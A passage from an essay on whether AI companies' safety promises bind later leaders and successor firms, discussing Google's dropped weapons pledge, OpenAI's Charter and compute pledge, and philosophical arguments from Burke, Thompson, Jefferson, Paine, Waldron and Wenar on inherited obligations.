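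Employees may also want to keep a commitment that their company is abandoning. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a former employee's account of trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to federal immigration and security agencies, and then from signing a military AI deal without limits. The writer wanted the company's ethics commitments "to hold under pressure", but could only campaign and then leave. An employee in that position bears little responsibility if the company breaks its promise. The company is still responsible, and the people with the most power over its decisions were usually the freest to turn down their jobs.

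### Restructurings, mergers and sales

A company that changes its name, its owners or its internal divisions remains the same legal person and keeps its obligations. If it moves its business into a new subsidiary, the parent stays bound, but the subsidiary is bound only if it agrees to take on the parent's obligations. The parent can usually arrange this because it controls the subsidiary.

In a merger, the obligations pass automatically. Under Delaware's corporation statute, the surviving company takes on the debts, liabilities and duties of both firms. The statute covers legal duties, but the same reasoning extends to promises no court would enforce. A merged company can't excuse itself on the grounds that the firm that made the promise no longer exists, because the merger is what ended that firm's separate existence. If the two firms had different safety frameworks, the merged company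 can usually honour both by following the stricter one.

When a company buys another's assets, the seller keeps its obligations and the buyer takes on only those it agrees to. American courts make exceptions if the sale is really a merger, if the buyer is merely the seller under a new name, or if the parties designed the sale to cheat creditors. California's supreme court went further in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). A man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold its factory, name and goodwill to a new company and dissolved. The court held the new company liable because it continued to make the same ladders, and partly because it is fair for a company that benefits from its predecessor's goodwill to bear the burdens attached to it.

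AI companies sometimes do deals that resemble asset purchases. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a signatory of the 2023 White House commitments, and licensed its models. Inflection still had its commitments but had lost most of the people who could carry them out. This did little harm because Microsoft had signed the same commitments, but another buyer might have signed none. A company that promises to test a model for dangerous abilities and then sells the model should require the buyer to take over the promise. Otherwise, the company breaks its promise by making itself unable to keep it.

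The cases below are ordered from strongest continuity to weakest. The order depends mainly on how directly one can trace a line from the body that made the promise to the body that could now keep it, and on whether anyone put the link between them in writing. It depends much less on how many of the original people remain.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's case has the strongest continuity because neither the company nor its chief executive changed. In 2018, Sundar Pichai published principles pledging that Google would not develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that the pledge followed an outcry over Project Maven, Google's AI contract with the Pentagon. Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. When asked about the change, a spokesperson referred reporters to a company blog post that did not mention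 the old promises (Fortune, 2025).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the removal in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means Google can't excuse the removal by saying that new managers hadn't made the promise. He argued that circumstances had changed, because capable models were now widely available and democracies were under threat.

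Hassabis also told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that Google's principles had not changed, since it had always weighed benefits against harms. But by ruling out weapons, Google had committed not to reconsider them each time the benefits looked large, and it has since dropped that commitment.

Although Google is still the same organisation, its pledge was not a strong promise. Google made it publicly without naming anyone it was promising, and Pichai wrote in 2018 that the company was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. The Google employees who had protested against Maven probably have the best claim, since the pledge was largely a response to them.

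Google had reportedly made a firmer promise earlier, when it bought DeepMind in 2014. According to TIME, the laboratory's leaders obtained a promise that their AI would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. When Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract ruling out military use, Hassabis did not dispute it and replied that "we've updated things" to take account of a more dangerous world. The contract isn't public, so its wording and any provision for changing it are unknown.

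If the reports are right, Google made this promise to a specific party, who could release Google from it. The founders are more plausible promisees than DeepMind as a company. Google owned DeepMind as soon as the sale closed and could have had it grant a release the next day, so a promise to the company would have been worthless from the start. Hassabis's defence of the new policy may amount to a release on his part, though he was a Google employee when he gave it. It can't release Google from what it owed his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, if Google promised them too.

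The deal also shows how secrecy weakens a commitment as staff change. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up a board to prevent abuse of the technology. The Guardian asked repeatedly who sat on the board and what it discussed. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and that its business was confidential. A manager who joined later could hardly accept terms she had no way to read, or be blamed for neglecting them.

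Staff have since tried to enforce the substance of the promise themselves. DeepMind employees wrote to their leaders asking them to end military users' access to the laboratory's technology and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. Four people told TIME that Google had still done neither three months after the letter. According to Fortune (2026), after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, more than 600 employees signed an open letter against it, and DeepMind workers sought to end military use through their union.

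### The OpenAI Charter after the restructuring

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was only a nonprofit. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

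OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as a feature of the company's structure that gave it the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

The clause survived, at least on paper. The nonprofit that issued the Charter still exists, and it appoints and can remove the directors of the new company (the "PBC"). Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the new company will publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice lists the use of those principles among the commitments it secured before it agreed not to object. One can therefore trace the promise in writing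 from the body that made it to the body that now builds the models. The case ranks below Google's because Google's involves no such transfer.

The agreement gives the Charter less protection than the mission. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the new company's mission or control, but neither the notice clause nor the list of changes that need the nonprofit's written approval mentions the Charter. The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address, so it is arguable whether it means the text of October 2025 or whatever the page contains at the time. But the agreement can end only if both parties consent in writing, so neither OpenAI nor a later attorney general can end it alone.

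The nonprofit's control also depends on who exercises it. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. On French's account, or List and Pettit's, the nonprofit and the company are still two agents, because their boards have different purposes and rules even when the same people sit on both. But if the company wants to drop the Charter, nearly all the directors who could object on the nonprofit's behalf will be people who proposed dropping it.

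*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five principles that guide OpenAI's work. They don't commit OpenAI to stop competing, and say only that it expects to need to collaborate at times with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That was premature, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with its clause on stepping aside, and a chief executive's post can't amend an agreement between the nonprofit and a state. But although Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, he didn't mention the Charter or explain why the clause was missing from the new principles.

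OpenAI's leaders have since moved further from the thinking behind the company's earlier promise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. A company that came to think its promise rested on a mistaken view of competition would have a reason to seek release from it, but would still have to ask. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) also reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement at the restructuring, which makes the Charter's explicit language on safety more important.

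### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, and the company was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work. Both men left in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received this allocation.

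The departures don't affect the pledge, because OpenAI was going to provide the compute that Sutskever and Leike were going to use. Similarly, if a university promises money to a laboratory and the laboratory's head resigns, the university's promise still holds.

Whether OpenAI broke the pledge is less clear than the reports suggest. OpenAI dedicated the compute "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under that wording, it could keep the pledge without giving the full amount to the Superalignment team, and it has until July 2027. The sources' accounts to Fortune are strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence about the company as a whole. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much compute it has used for this research.

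The pledge has also become easier to keep, because it covers a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it has acquired since. If the company had 100 units of compute then and has 1,000 now, the 20 units it pledged have fallen from 20% of its supply to 2%. A later manager can hardly argue that growth has made the pledge too hard to keep.

Recruits have the strongest claim, because the announcement that contained the pledge also invited researchers to apply. Someone who joined the team for the promised compute had the company's own assurance, and the company has since closed the team.

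Until October 2025, this case had the same continuity as Google's, with the same company and, apart from a few days, the same chief executive. It now ranks below the Charter because the business has moved into a new corporate form and the California agreement doesn't cover compute. The moral case for continuity is still good. The for-profit arm became the new company and kept the computers, so it can't reasonably disown a promise about how to use them. But this argument depends on the facts of the restructuring, whereas the case for the Charter can rest on a signed document.

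### A company founded by people who left

Sutskever, one of the two people named in the pledge, co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI. The new company does not owe 20% of its compute to alignment research, because it didn't make the pledge, didn't take over OpenAI's business, and wasn't trying to help OpenAI escape its obligations.

The same goes for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI a few years after the Charter appeared. While they worked at OpenAI, they had to do their part in any duty the Charter created. That responsibility ended when they left, and Anthropic never adopted the Charter. If Anthropic came close to AGI first, and counted as value-aligned and safety-conscious, it would instead be the project that OpenAI had undertaken to assist under the clause.

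Founders are still bound by any promises they made as individuals. A research director who personally assured a colleague that she would never work on autonomous weapons is still bound by that assurance after she changes employer. A new company would also inherit obligations if it were really the old one under another name, as when the owners of a signatory move its models, staff and customers into a new company and leave the commitments behind in an empty one. The courts' exception for a buyer that merely continues the seller is morally right in that case too, because the owners would have made the change to escape the commitments.

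## The case that obligations pass from one generation to the next

Even if Kress denied that a company can make promises, and that she accepted Nvidia's when she took Huang's job, she would still have to answer an older argument that philosophers developed about nations. They argued that people who expect their successors to keep promises must keep the ones their predecessors left them. If so, the many citizens who think they ought to honour their country's treaties and debts are right, even though few citizens ever agreed to either.

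### Burke's partnership

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for thinking they could rebuild their country from nothing. He wrote that society is a contract whose partners include the dead and people not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He contrasted it with a trade partnership, which people take up "for a little temporary interest" and dissolve when they please.

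Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, points out that this contract between generations is strange. Nobody signed it, and the generation that broke its terms is gone by the time the injured generation could complain. Any enforcer would have to be alive, and so would have a reason to favour the living.

Dees still defends a modest version. Dees thinks society is more like a marriage than a medical practice shared by several doctors. The doctors will end the practice when it stops serving them, but spouses usually want the marriage itself to last, because each can plan a career or a family around the other's support. People likewise take on long projects because they expect society to continue. But most people never consented to society's terms, so those terms have authority only if they serve everyone better than having no partnership would. The terms must also be reciprocal, so no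 generation may impose on another an obligation it would refuse to fulfil itself.

Dees derives only a small duty to the dead from this. The living should take a sound tradition into account and weigh what they would lose by dropping it, but they may then drop it. He thinks a stronger duty would let the dead dictate how people live, which was Thomas Paine's complaint against Burke. People owe nothing to a tradition that promotes something evil. Dees's example is the Confederacy, for which one of his ancestors fought.

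He adds that a practice only one generation old is not yet a tradition, so successors need not presume in its favour. The AI commitments of 2023 are much younger. If later leaders are obliged to keep them, it is because they are promises that other people may be relying on, and Burke's partnership has little to do with promises as such.

### Thompson's argument

Janna Thompson, a philosopher at La Trobe University in Melbourne, gave promises a larger role. She set out an early version of her argument in *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999) and developed it in a 2009 chapter, which the University of Notre Dame's *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"* quotes at length. The combined argument has five steps.

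1. Most people have interests that reach beyond their own lifetimes.
2. Such interests are central to a meaningful life, so a good society enables people to pursue them.
3. People can pursue them with confidence only if their successors do certain things, and this entitles them to demand those things.
4. Anyone who makes such demands of successors must accept demands of the same kind from predecessors.
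5. One thing people reasonably demand is that their successors keep promises meant to outlast whoever made them.

It follows that people can have a duty to keep promises they did not make.

Thompson uses "interest" to mean something a person values and builds her hopes, plans and desires around. A "lifetime-transcending" interest concerns things that happened before she was born or could happen after she dies. Parents who worry about how their grandchildren will fare have one, and so does anyone who wants her country to put right an old wrong. Thompson draws on philosophers who think a life without such interests would be impoverished, because ideals and causes connect people to something larger than themselves.

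Thompson's main example of a justified demand concerns slander. If anyone could tell malicious lies about the dead for profit, a person who had devoted her life to a cause could not count on her work being of any use to it after her death. She may therefore demand that her survivors leave her reputation alone. The demand rests on her need, while alive, for enough confidence in her successors to make the work worth doing, so Thompson does not have to show that a lie can harm the dead.

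The case of Aunt Mabel shows most clearly why people who make demands of their survivors should accept such demands themselves. Mabel is a fundamentalist Christian who wants a church burial with all her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who thinks people should donate their organs and be cremated without ceremony. He expects his own survivors to follow his wishes about his body. Mabel is making the same kind of demand, so he should follow her wishes even though they are quite different from his.

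Thompson distinguishes promises that end with the person who made them from "person independent promises", which do not. Marriage vows lapse when one spouse dies. Many other promises and contracts carry no presumption that the obligation ends at death, and people tend to think their successors should fulfil these. According to *Section 3.37 Death of a Person or Destruction of a Thing* (2016), part of a guide to contract law, American courts similarly ask whether successors can perform the promised act when a death makes it impossible to carry out a contract. If a portrait painter dies, nobody else can paint the portrait her client commissioned, but her heirs can still return his deposit.

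The White House accord does not depend on who runs Nvidia, since any chief executive can hire an auditor. If Huang had promised to read every safety report himself, that promise would have ended when he resigned, but people who had relied on it could reasonably ask Kress what would replace it.

Thompson accepts that people can make unfair or unrealistic demands of their successors, and that other considerations can outweigh even a reasonable demand. The inherited duty is therefore pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but can be overridden.

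### Whether anyone can owe something to the dead

Michael Ridge argues more directly, in *Giving the Dead Their Due* (2003), that the dead themselves have claims on the living. Vernon (2009), in *Intergenerational Rights?*, describes Ridge's argument for reparations for American slavery. Enslaved people had a powerful interest in the welfare of their descendants, partly because family was one of the few areas of life in which they sometimes had any freedom. Helping those descendants now therefore advances an interest of the enslaved people themselves. On this view, the claim still belongs to the people who were wronged, so there is no need to explain how it passed from one generation to another. Stemplowska, in *Duties to the Dead*, similarly argues that the living can mitigate some of the injustice done to people who have since died, and sometimes have a duty to do so.

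The obvious objection is that the dead no longer exist and can't have interests. Defenders reply that a person can be harmed without knowing it, as when someone is slandered and never hears of it. This is true, but the slandered person still exists. Whether the dead can have rights depends on the theory of rights. They have none if having a right means being able to enforce or waive it, but they might have some if it means only that a duty protects one of your interests, provided an interest can outlive the person who had it.

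The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a third position, "surviving duties", which does not assume that the dead have rights or interests. A living promisee's right to have the promise kept rests partly on reasons that everybody shares, such as the value of being able to trust promises. Those reasons remain after she dies, so the duty can continue even though nobody holds the right any longer.

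Promises to dead promisees are still a hard case. In *Promises to the Dead*, James Taylor (2021) examines the four major accounts of what a promisor owes a promisee, including the assurance account that Scanlon defends. He argues that under all four, no one owes it to a dead promisee to keep a promise, though breaking it might wrong living people.

Very little of this difficulty applies to AI. "Generations" of chief executives last a few years, and most end in resignation rather than death, so Huang can speak for himself if Kress drops the audit. More importantly, most of the people and governments who heard the companies' promises are still around to hold the companies to them.

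In the AI case, it is the promisor who has gone. Neither Ridge's argument nor the idea of surviving duties explains who must then keep the promise. On the encyclopedia's account, a duty survives only if there is an appropriate person to bear it, and Kress would dispute who that is after a change of leadership. Vernon raises a related objection to Ridge, that claims of this kind are impersonal, so it hardly matters who satisfies them. But it matters a great deal who keeps a promise, since Google could not fulfil Nvidia's commitment by hiring a second auditor for its own models. Thompson's argument is more useful because it identifies particular people as the successors and gives them a reason to act.

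### Unfair demands, and people who make none

Her test for a legitimate demand is whether you would accept a similar one from your own predecessors. Few people would agree to carry on a grandfather's business or adopt his religion, so they can't require the same of their grandchildren.

The test gives less certain results for wishes about things that later people will have to live with. *What We Owe the Past*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical conservationist who devotes her life to protecting biodiversity. By 2100 her grandchildren have covered the earth with six species chosen for cuteness, and they laugh as they read her will. Most readers will feel that she has a complaint, but much of its force comes from the value of biodiversity. If her dearest cause had been keeping women out of her golf club, her grandchildren could dismiss it with a clear conscience. A predecessor's wishes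 seem to count for little unless what she wanted had some merit.

Promises are different because they involve other people. Huang can't demand that Kress share his opinion of outside auditors, or continue a project simply because it was his. He can more reasonably ask her not to let down people who relied on what he told them in Nvidia's name.

Thompson's test also has a weakness. Fanatics who gladly submit to their predecessors' creed might conclude that they may impose it on their successors. To rule this out, Thompson would need to add that a demand is fair only if people with other values could also reasonably accept it. A demand to keep promises meets that condition more easily than a demand to follow a creed.

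It is harder to explain why someone who asks nothing of her successors should owe her predecessors anything. Thompson considers a miser who cares only about having money and a millionaire who buys great paintings to lock them away. She answers that both depend on interests like those they seem to lack. The miser gloats over money rather than brightly coloured string because he expects people to go on treating money as valuable, and the millionaire enjoys hiding the paintings because other people value them as a heritage.

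This reply is ingenious, but depending on other people's attitudes is not the same as demanding something of them. Thompson's better reply is that people have moral reasons to support the whole practice of making and fulfilling such demands, whatever they personally want from it. Similarly, even someone who owns almost nothing shouldn't steal. But if that is right, the duty rests on the value of the practice, and pointing out that a person makes such demands herself mainly stops her from denying it.

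A chief executive can hardly avoid making promises that depend on her successors. Kress is an interim leader, so somebody else will have to keep almost anything she promises for more than a few months ahead. If she agrees to supply chips in 2028, or grants an engineer shares that vest over four years, she is counting on her successors to honour the agreement. She might reply that these are contracts, which courts enforce, and that she isn't asking anyone to honour a public statement. That position is consistent, but she would abandon it as soon as she published a safety commitment with no end date and wanted people to believe it.

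### Benefit and membership

Two other arguments for inherited obligations are common. One is that whoever benefits from an arrangement should also bear its burdens. David Miller writes in *On Nationality* (1995) that a nation's forebears "toiled and spilt their blood" for it, so those born into it inherit an obligation to continue their work. The other argument is that people owe a duty of gratitude to past generations. Thompson considers Lawrence Becker's *Reciprocity* (1986) the best defence of this duty.

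Robert Nozick raised a well-known difficulty for arguments from benefit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you never asked for the entertainment and people can't put you in their debt by giving you things.

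Kress is in a weaker position than Nozick's listener, because Nvidia sought whatever it gained from signing the accord, and she now runs the company that has it. But an argument from benefit makes the size of the duty depend on the size of the gain. If the accord brought Nvidia no goodwill, the argument would give Nvidia no duty, even though it had promised just as much. The argument also applies to companies that promised nothing. If Congress left the industry alone because of the accord, Microsoft would benefit without having signed. Perhaps Microsoft would owe something to the companies that bore the cost, but it would not have inherited a promise.

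The argument from membership bases inherited obligations on people's identity as members of a community. Alasdair MacIntyre wrote in *After Virtue* (1981) that he inherits debts and obligations from his family, his city and his nation, and that these form his "moral starting point". Yael Tamir holds that belonging to a nation means keeping faith with its history. Sparrow (2000) argues in "History and Collective Responsibility" that non-Aboriginal Australians today can be collectively responsible for past injustices to Aboriginal people because they belong to a community that extends back in time and continue to take part in the same injustices.

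Sparrow's second point matters because membership alone would justify too many obligations. A young man born into a feuding clan inherits an expectation that he will kill somebody, but he has no duty to do it. MacIntyre calls such an inheritance a starting point, so people can reject some of it, but they then need a way to decide which inherited debts are genuine. The argument also gives little reason to accept these debts to people who feel no particular attachment to the group. Thompson tries to reach the same conclusion about communities with fewer assumptions about identity. She starts from what individuals need for a meaningful life, and then argues that they belong to a community with duties across generations.

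### From nations to laboratories

Suppose the head of an AI laboratory pledges that it will never release a model able to help someone make a biological weapon, even after she retires. She cares about what happens after her time, and her pledge is worth little unless later leaders keep it. She then finds that her predecessor promised outside testers access to every model before release, and she wants to drop that promise because the testing is slow. Thompson's argument implies that she should keep it unless she has a reason she would accept from a successor who wanted to drop the weapons pledge, and delay is not such a reason.

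Holden Karnofsky's position at Anthropic is similar to hers. He led the removal of a pause commitment that others had made, yet the new commitments in version 3.0 are useful only if later leaders keep them. He could consistently say that his successors may treat his commitments as he treated the old ones, by changing them openly and giving reasons. But then he can't ask outsiders to trust the new commitments more than that allows.

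The case also shows a gap in Thompson's argument, which explains what leaders owe to one another. A leader who breaks her predecessors' promises is badly placed to complain when her successors break hers. But the outside testers have broken no promises, and their complaint comes from the original promise, not from how one chief executive treated another. Thompson's argument can at most explain why the new leader has to answer that complaint.

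A laboratory resembles a nation in the ways this argument depends on. It outlasts its staff, and employees, customers and governments plan around its commitments. Some researchers also choose a laboratory because they hope to prevent a catastrophe that might come long after they have left. That hope is as clear a lifetime-transcending interest as any of Thompson's examples.

In other respects, a company is the kind of association that Burke contrasted with society. Its owners may close it when it stops making money, and nobody thinks this wrongs their predecessors. Its members are not descended from one another. An executive hired from a rival has no ancestors in the firm, and it would be odd for her to regard its history as her moral starting point. The membership argument therefore gives little support to the claim that companies inherit obligations.

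Employees also join by choice and can leave, which weakens any appeal to identity but makes it easier to argue that a chief executive is bound, because she chose the office. Thompson's argument is most needed for people who had no such choice, mainly citizens. For company leaders it works best as a supplement, as a reply to an executive who admits that she took the job but insists that nobody can owe anything because of a predecessor's promise.

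Thompson's argument applies more directly to governments, since it concerns agreements that later generations are supposed to honour. But the AI summits are so recent that, although the ministers have changed, most of the people in whose name Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration are still its citizens. The question will become intergenerational only if such declarations are still in force several decades from now.

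### Promises a leader cannot make for successors

If later leaders can inherit promises, earlier leaders can burden people who had no say, and that power must have limits. The simplest limit is that nobody can pass on a duty to do wrong. If a chief executive privately assures an investor that the company will hide a dangerous capability from regulators, her successor has no duty to keep that promise and owes the investor at most an explanation.

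Leaders also cannot make binding promises about things outside their authority. They may decide how the company will use its computers or which customers it will serve, but they have no authority over the consciences of people it has yet to hire. A promise that no future researcher will ever criticise the company's models therefore puts no duty on those researchers.

Some promises are unfair because one set of leaders gets the credit for making them and the next has to keep them. States face this problem with debt. Under the doctrine of odious debt, a people need not repay money that an oppressive regime borrowed without their consent and for purposes that didn't benefit them. Axel Gosseries, writing about the foreign debts of the poorest countries, prefers to ask what a fair distribution would require. He argues that this approach can take account of the separateness of generations, which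 the odious debt doctrine can't do. He also wants to preserve creditors' incentives to lend, since poor countries will need to borrow again.

Both considerations apply to safety commitments. Imagine a chief executive who pledges half the company's computing power to safety research, starting the year after she retires. She would be praised for a pledge that her successor has to fund. The successor would have good grounds to ask for new terms, though she should consider that researchers who see one such pledge collapse will be slower to believe the next. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge was fairer in this respect because it took effect at once and the leaders who made it would bear part of the cost.

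The hardest limit to draw concerns promises that take away a successor's power to judge for herself. Vernon contrasts scientists with the framers of constitutions. A scientist hopes her hypothesis will survive later scrutiny, and if later scientists reject it, she has failed. Framers fear that a future majority may strip a minority of its rights, so they deliberately make that difficult. If the majority does it anyway, the framers will think the majority has failed. Vernon thinks such constraints should be guided by what is constant in human experience, and should protect later people from harms, such as political oppression, that threaten any generation.

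Some provisions in safety frameworks are hypotheses about how to detect danger, such as the choice of a test for a model's biological knowledge. An earlier leader should not force these on successors who know more. Others, such as a rule against releasing a model that would help someone start a pandemic, are closer to constitutional rights, because they protect people against harms they will fear as much in ten years as they do now. A leader may reasonably try to make such a rule hard to change. She would have much less right to promise that the company will always publish its models' weights, since a successor who discovered that a model was dangerous would have to either break the promise or release the model.

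## The case that only present justice counts

Kress could agree with Thompson that people depend on their successors and still think this has no bearing on whether to hire the auditor. She might ask only whether people need the protection an auditor would give them and whether Nvidia owes it to them. If it does, she would have to hire the auditor even if Huang had never gone to the White House, and if it doesn't, his signature doesn't create that obligation.

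The justice-only view holds that what a later actor should do depends entirely on what justice requires toward people living now or in the future. Justice here covers whatever people are entitled to demand of one another, including protection from serious risks. An earlier actor's promise may still matter, because people may have made plans around it, and those plans affect how to treat them fairly. But the mere fact that someone made the promise gives the later actor no further reason to keep it.

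The best argument for the view is a dilemma, which concludes that an old promise makes no difference to what a later actor should do. If the promise requires what justice requires, the later actor already has to do it. If it requires something else, the later actor can keep it only by treating someone unjustly, and a predecessor's promise can't give them permission to do that.

Nobody seems to have worked this argument out for companies' promises. Its parts come from older disputes about public debts, constitutions and reparations.

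### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a property and keep what it yields, without using the property up. Jefferson reasoned that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and his heirs or creditors get it only because society's laws give it to them. The man therefore has no natural right to burden the land with his debts. If he had, he could spend several generations' income in one lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought that a society has no more rights than its members put together, so it can't burden the land with its debts either.

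To work out how long a nation may bind itself, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real generations overlap, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults who agreed to a debt have died. He used a table of 23,994 deaths by age, published by the French naturalist Buffon. If that many people are born every year and live to the ages in the table, the society always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that no nation may extend a debt beyond that term. He thought laws and constitutions also expire after 19 years, and that to enforce one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

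Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry". The lenders would get no interest for 19 years, and then France would pay them 12.5% of the original loan every year forever. An unpaid debt at 5% compound interest grows about two and a half times in 19 years, so this is a fair return for the lenders. But the generation that spent the money would leave its successors to pay for all of it.

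Jefferson preferred laws that lapse unless people renew them. He thought the power to repeal laws did not leave successors free enough. Repeal is hard in practice, he argued, because factions take over assemblies, bribery corrupts them and some people have far more representation than others.

Much of the letter was commonplace, according to Sloan's *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993). Natural law writers had insisted since at least the seventeenth century that the earth is a common stock for people to live on.

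Jefferson's rule gives a new government very little freedom. Under it, a nation can bind itself for as long as most of the adults who made the commitment are alive, whoever governs in the meantime. Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so any duty the declaration created would last until late 2042 on Jefferson's lifespan figures, and longer on modern ones.

Jefferson's premise also fits companies badly. He held that each generation receives the earth from nature and so takes it free of its predecessors' debts. Kress received her powers from Nvidia, which makes her more like the heir in his letter, who gets land on condition that he pays the dead man's debts. Jefferson thought this condition came from society's laws and had no moral force of its own. He might have said the same about a condition on Kress's powers, but he could not have said that nature gave her those powers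 free of debt.

### Paine against rule by the dead

Thomas Paine attacked a narrower claim. Burke had relied on a declaration in which Parliament submitted the English people and their descendants to William and Mary for ever. In *The Rights of Man* (1791), Paine replied that the Parliament of 1688 could act for the people it represented, but had no power over people who did not yet exist. He wrote that "every age and generation must be as free to act for itself" as those before it.

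Unlike Jefferson, Paine thought that old laws stay in force until they are repealed. If the living could repeal a law and have not done so, he counted that as consent. His *Dissertation on first-principles of government* (1795) describes a nation as always existing and always renewing itself, with births every day, which makes it hard to name a date on which one generation takes over from another.

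By Paine's standard, the accord remains Nvidia's commitment until Kress openly withdraws from it. If she says nothing, people may take her silence as consent.

But Paine was writing about the power to govern, and Parliament had tried to give orders to people not yet born. A company that promises outside testers access to its models gives them a claim against the company, rather than giving its future managers orders in the same way. The testers are still there to press that claim. Someone can reject rule by the dead and still think the company owes the testers what it promised.

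### When circumstances change

More recent arguments for attending to the present come from work on historical injustice, which concerns what people owe now for wrongs that others committed long ago. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. While water is plentiful, each group may keep the others away from its waterhole. One group, purely out of greed, forces its way into another's and insists on sharing it, which is unjust. Then every other waterhole in that part of the plain dries up. The intruders now need the water to survive, and justice requires the owners to share it, so the intruders' continued use of the waterhole is no longer unjust.

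Waldron argues that what people are entitled to depends on their circumstances, so a change of circumstances can end an old entitlement. He calls this supersession. He developed the idea with New Zealand in mind. The British acquired most of the South Island there from the Ngai Tahu, a Maori tribe, for just over £14,750. The country's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and new farming methods and technology have transformed what the land can produce. Waldron finds it incredible that justice there still requires anything like what it required then. He accepts that apologies, and perhaps symbolic compensation, are due, but he thinks the "primary focus" of justice is on present people and resources.

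Waldron's account helps a new chief executive less than she might hope. It holds that the passage of time alone does not supersede a claim. Something that matters to justice has to change, such as who needs the water. Kress succeeding Huang at Nvidia is not such a change, because people face the same risks from the company's models. Any claim that the accord gave them in September 2026 was therefore just as good the day after Huang left.

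Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. Caleb Harrison argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that changed circumstances may end a claim to the return of what was taken, but not a claim to reparation. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, illustrates the distinction with a thief who destroys the bicycle he stole. He can't return it, but he still owes the owner something, such as money and an apology. Similarly, a laboratory that promised testers access to a model and then deleted the model can't give them that access, but it may owe them something for the work they lost.

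### Wenar's test, applied to promises

Wenar (2006), in *Reparations for the Future*, comes closer to the justice-only view. He accepts one limited principle about the past. If an injustice upsets someone's sensible expectations about the rights or resources she would have, she should get back as nearly as possible to where she was before. The principle covers theft and wrongful imprisonment, but it doesn't cover someone born into slavery, because she never had a better position to return to. She may still be owed a great deal because her present situation is unjust. Wenar thinks even the limited principle can be justified without appealing to the past, because it deters wrongdoers and because victims usually gain more from getting their property back than wrongdoers lose by returning it.

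Wenar offers what he calls a proof that, beyond this principle, past wrongs have little or no force of their own. If they had such force, they would sometimes outweigh the case for a just distribution of wealth and power. But he doubts that, if black and white Americans were now perfectly equal in wealth, power and prospects, people would still insist on reparations for slavery that made the distribution less just. He also observes that nobody calls on Japan to compensate the United States for Pearl Harbor, and suggests this is because Americans are not now worse off than they should be.

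We can try the same test on a promise. You promise a friend £50 toward her holiday when each of you already has exactly what a just distribution would give you. Most people would say you should still pay her, though this disturbs the distribution slightly. A promise therefore seems to have the independent force that Wenar finds missing from claims for old wrongs. A defender of the justice-only view might answer that the new distribution is also just, because you promised. But then a promise can change what justice requires, which the dilemma was supposed to rule out.

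Wenar argues that reparations can be necessary to restore the trust people need before they can cooperate justly. Although he was not writing about promises, this point helps the other side. A chief executive whose predecessor misled the staff about safety might have a similar reason to keep the old commitment, even if she thinks only the future matters.

### What the dilemma leaves out

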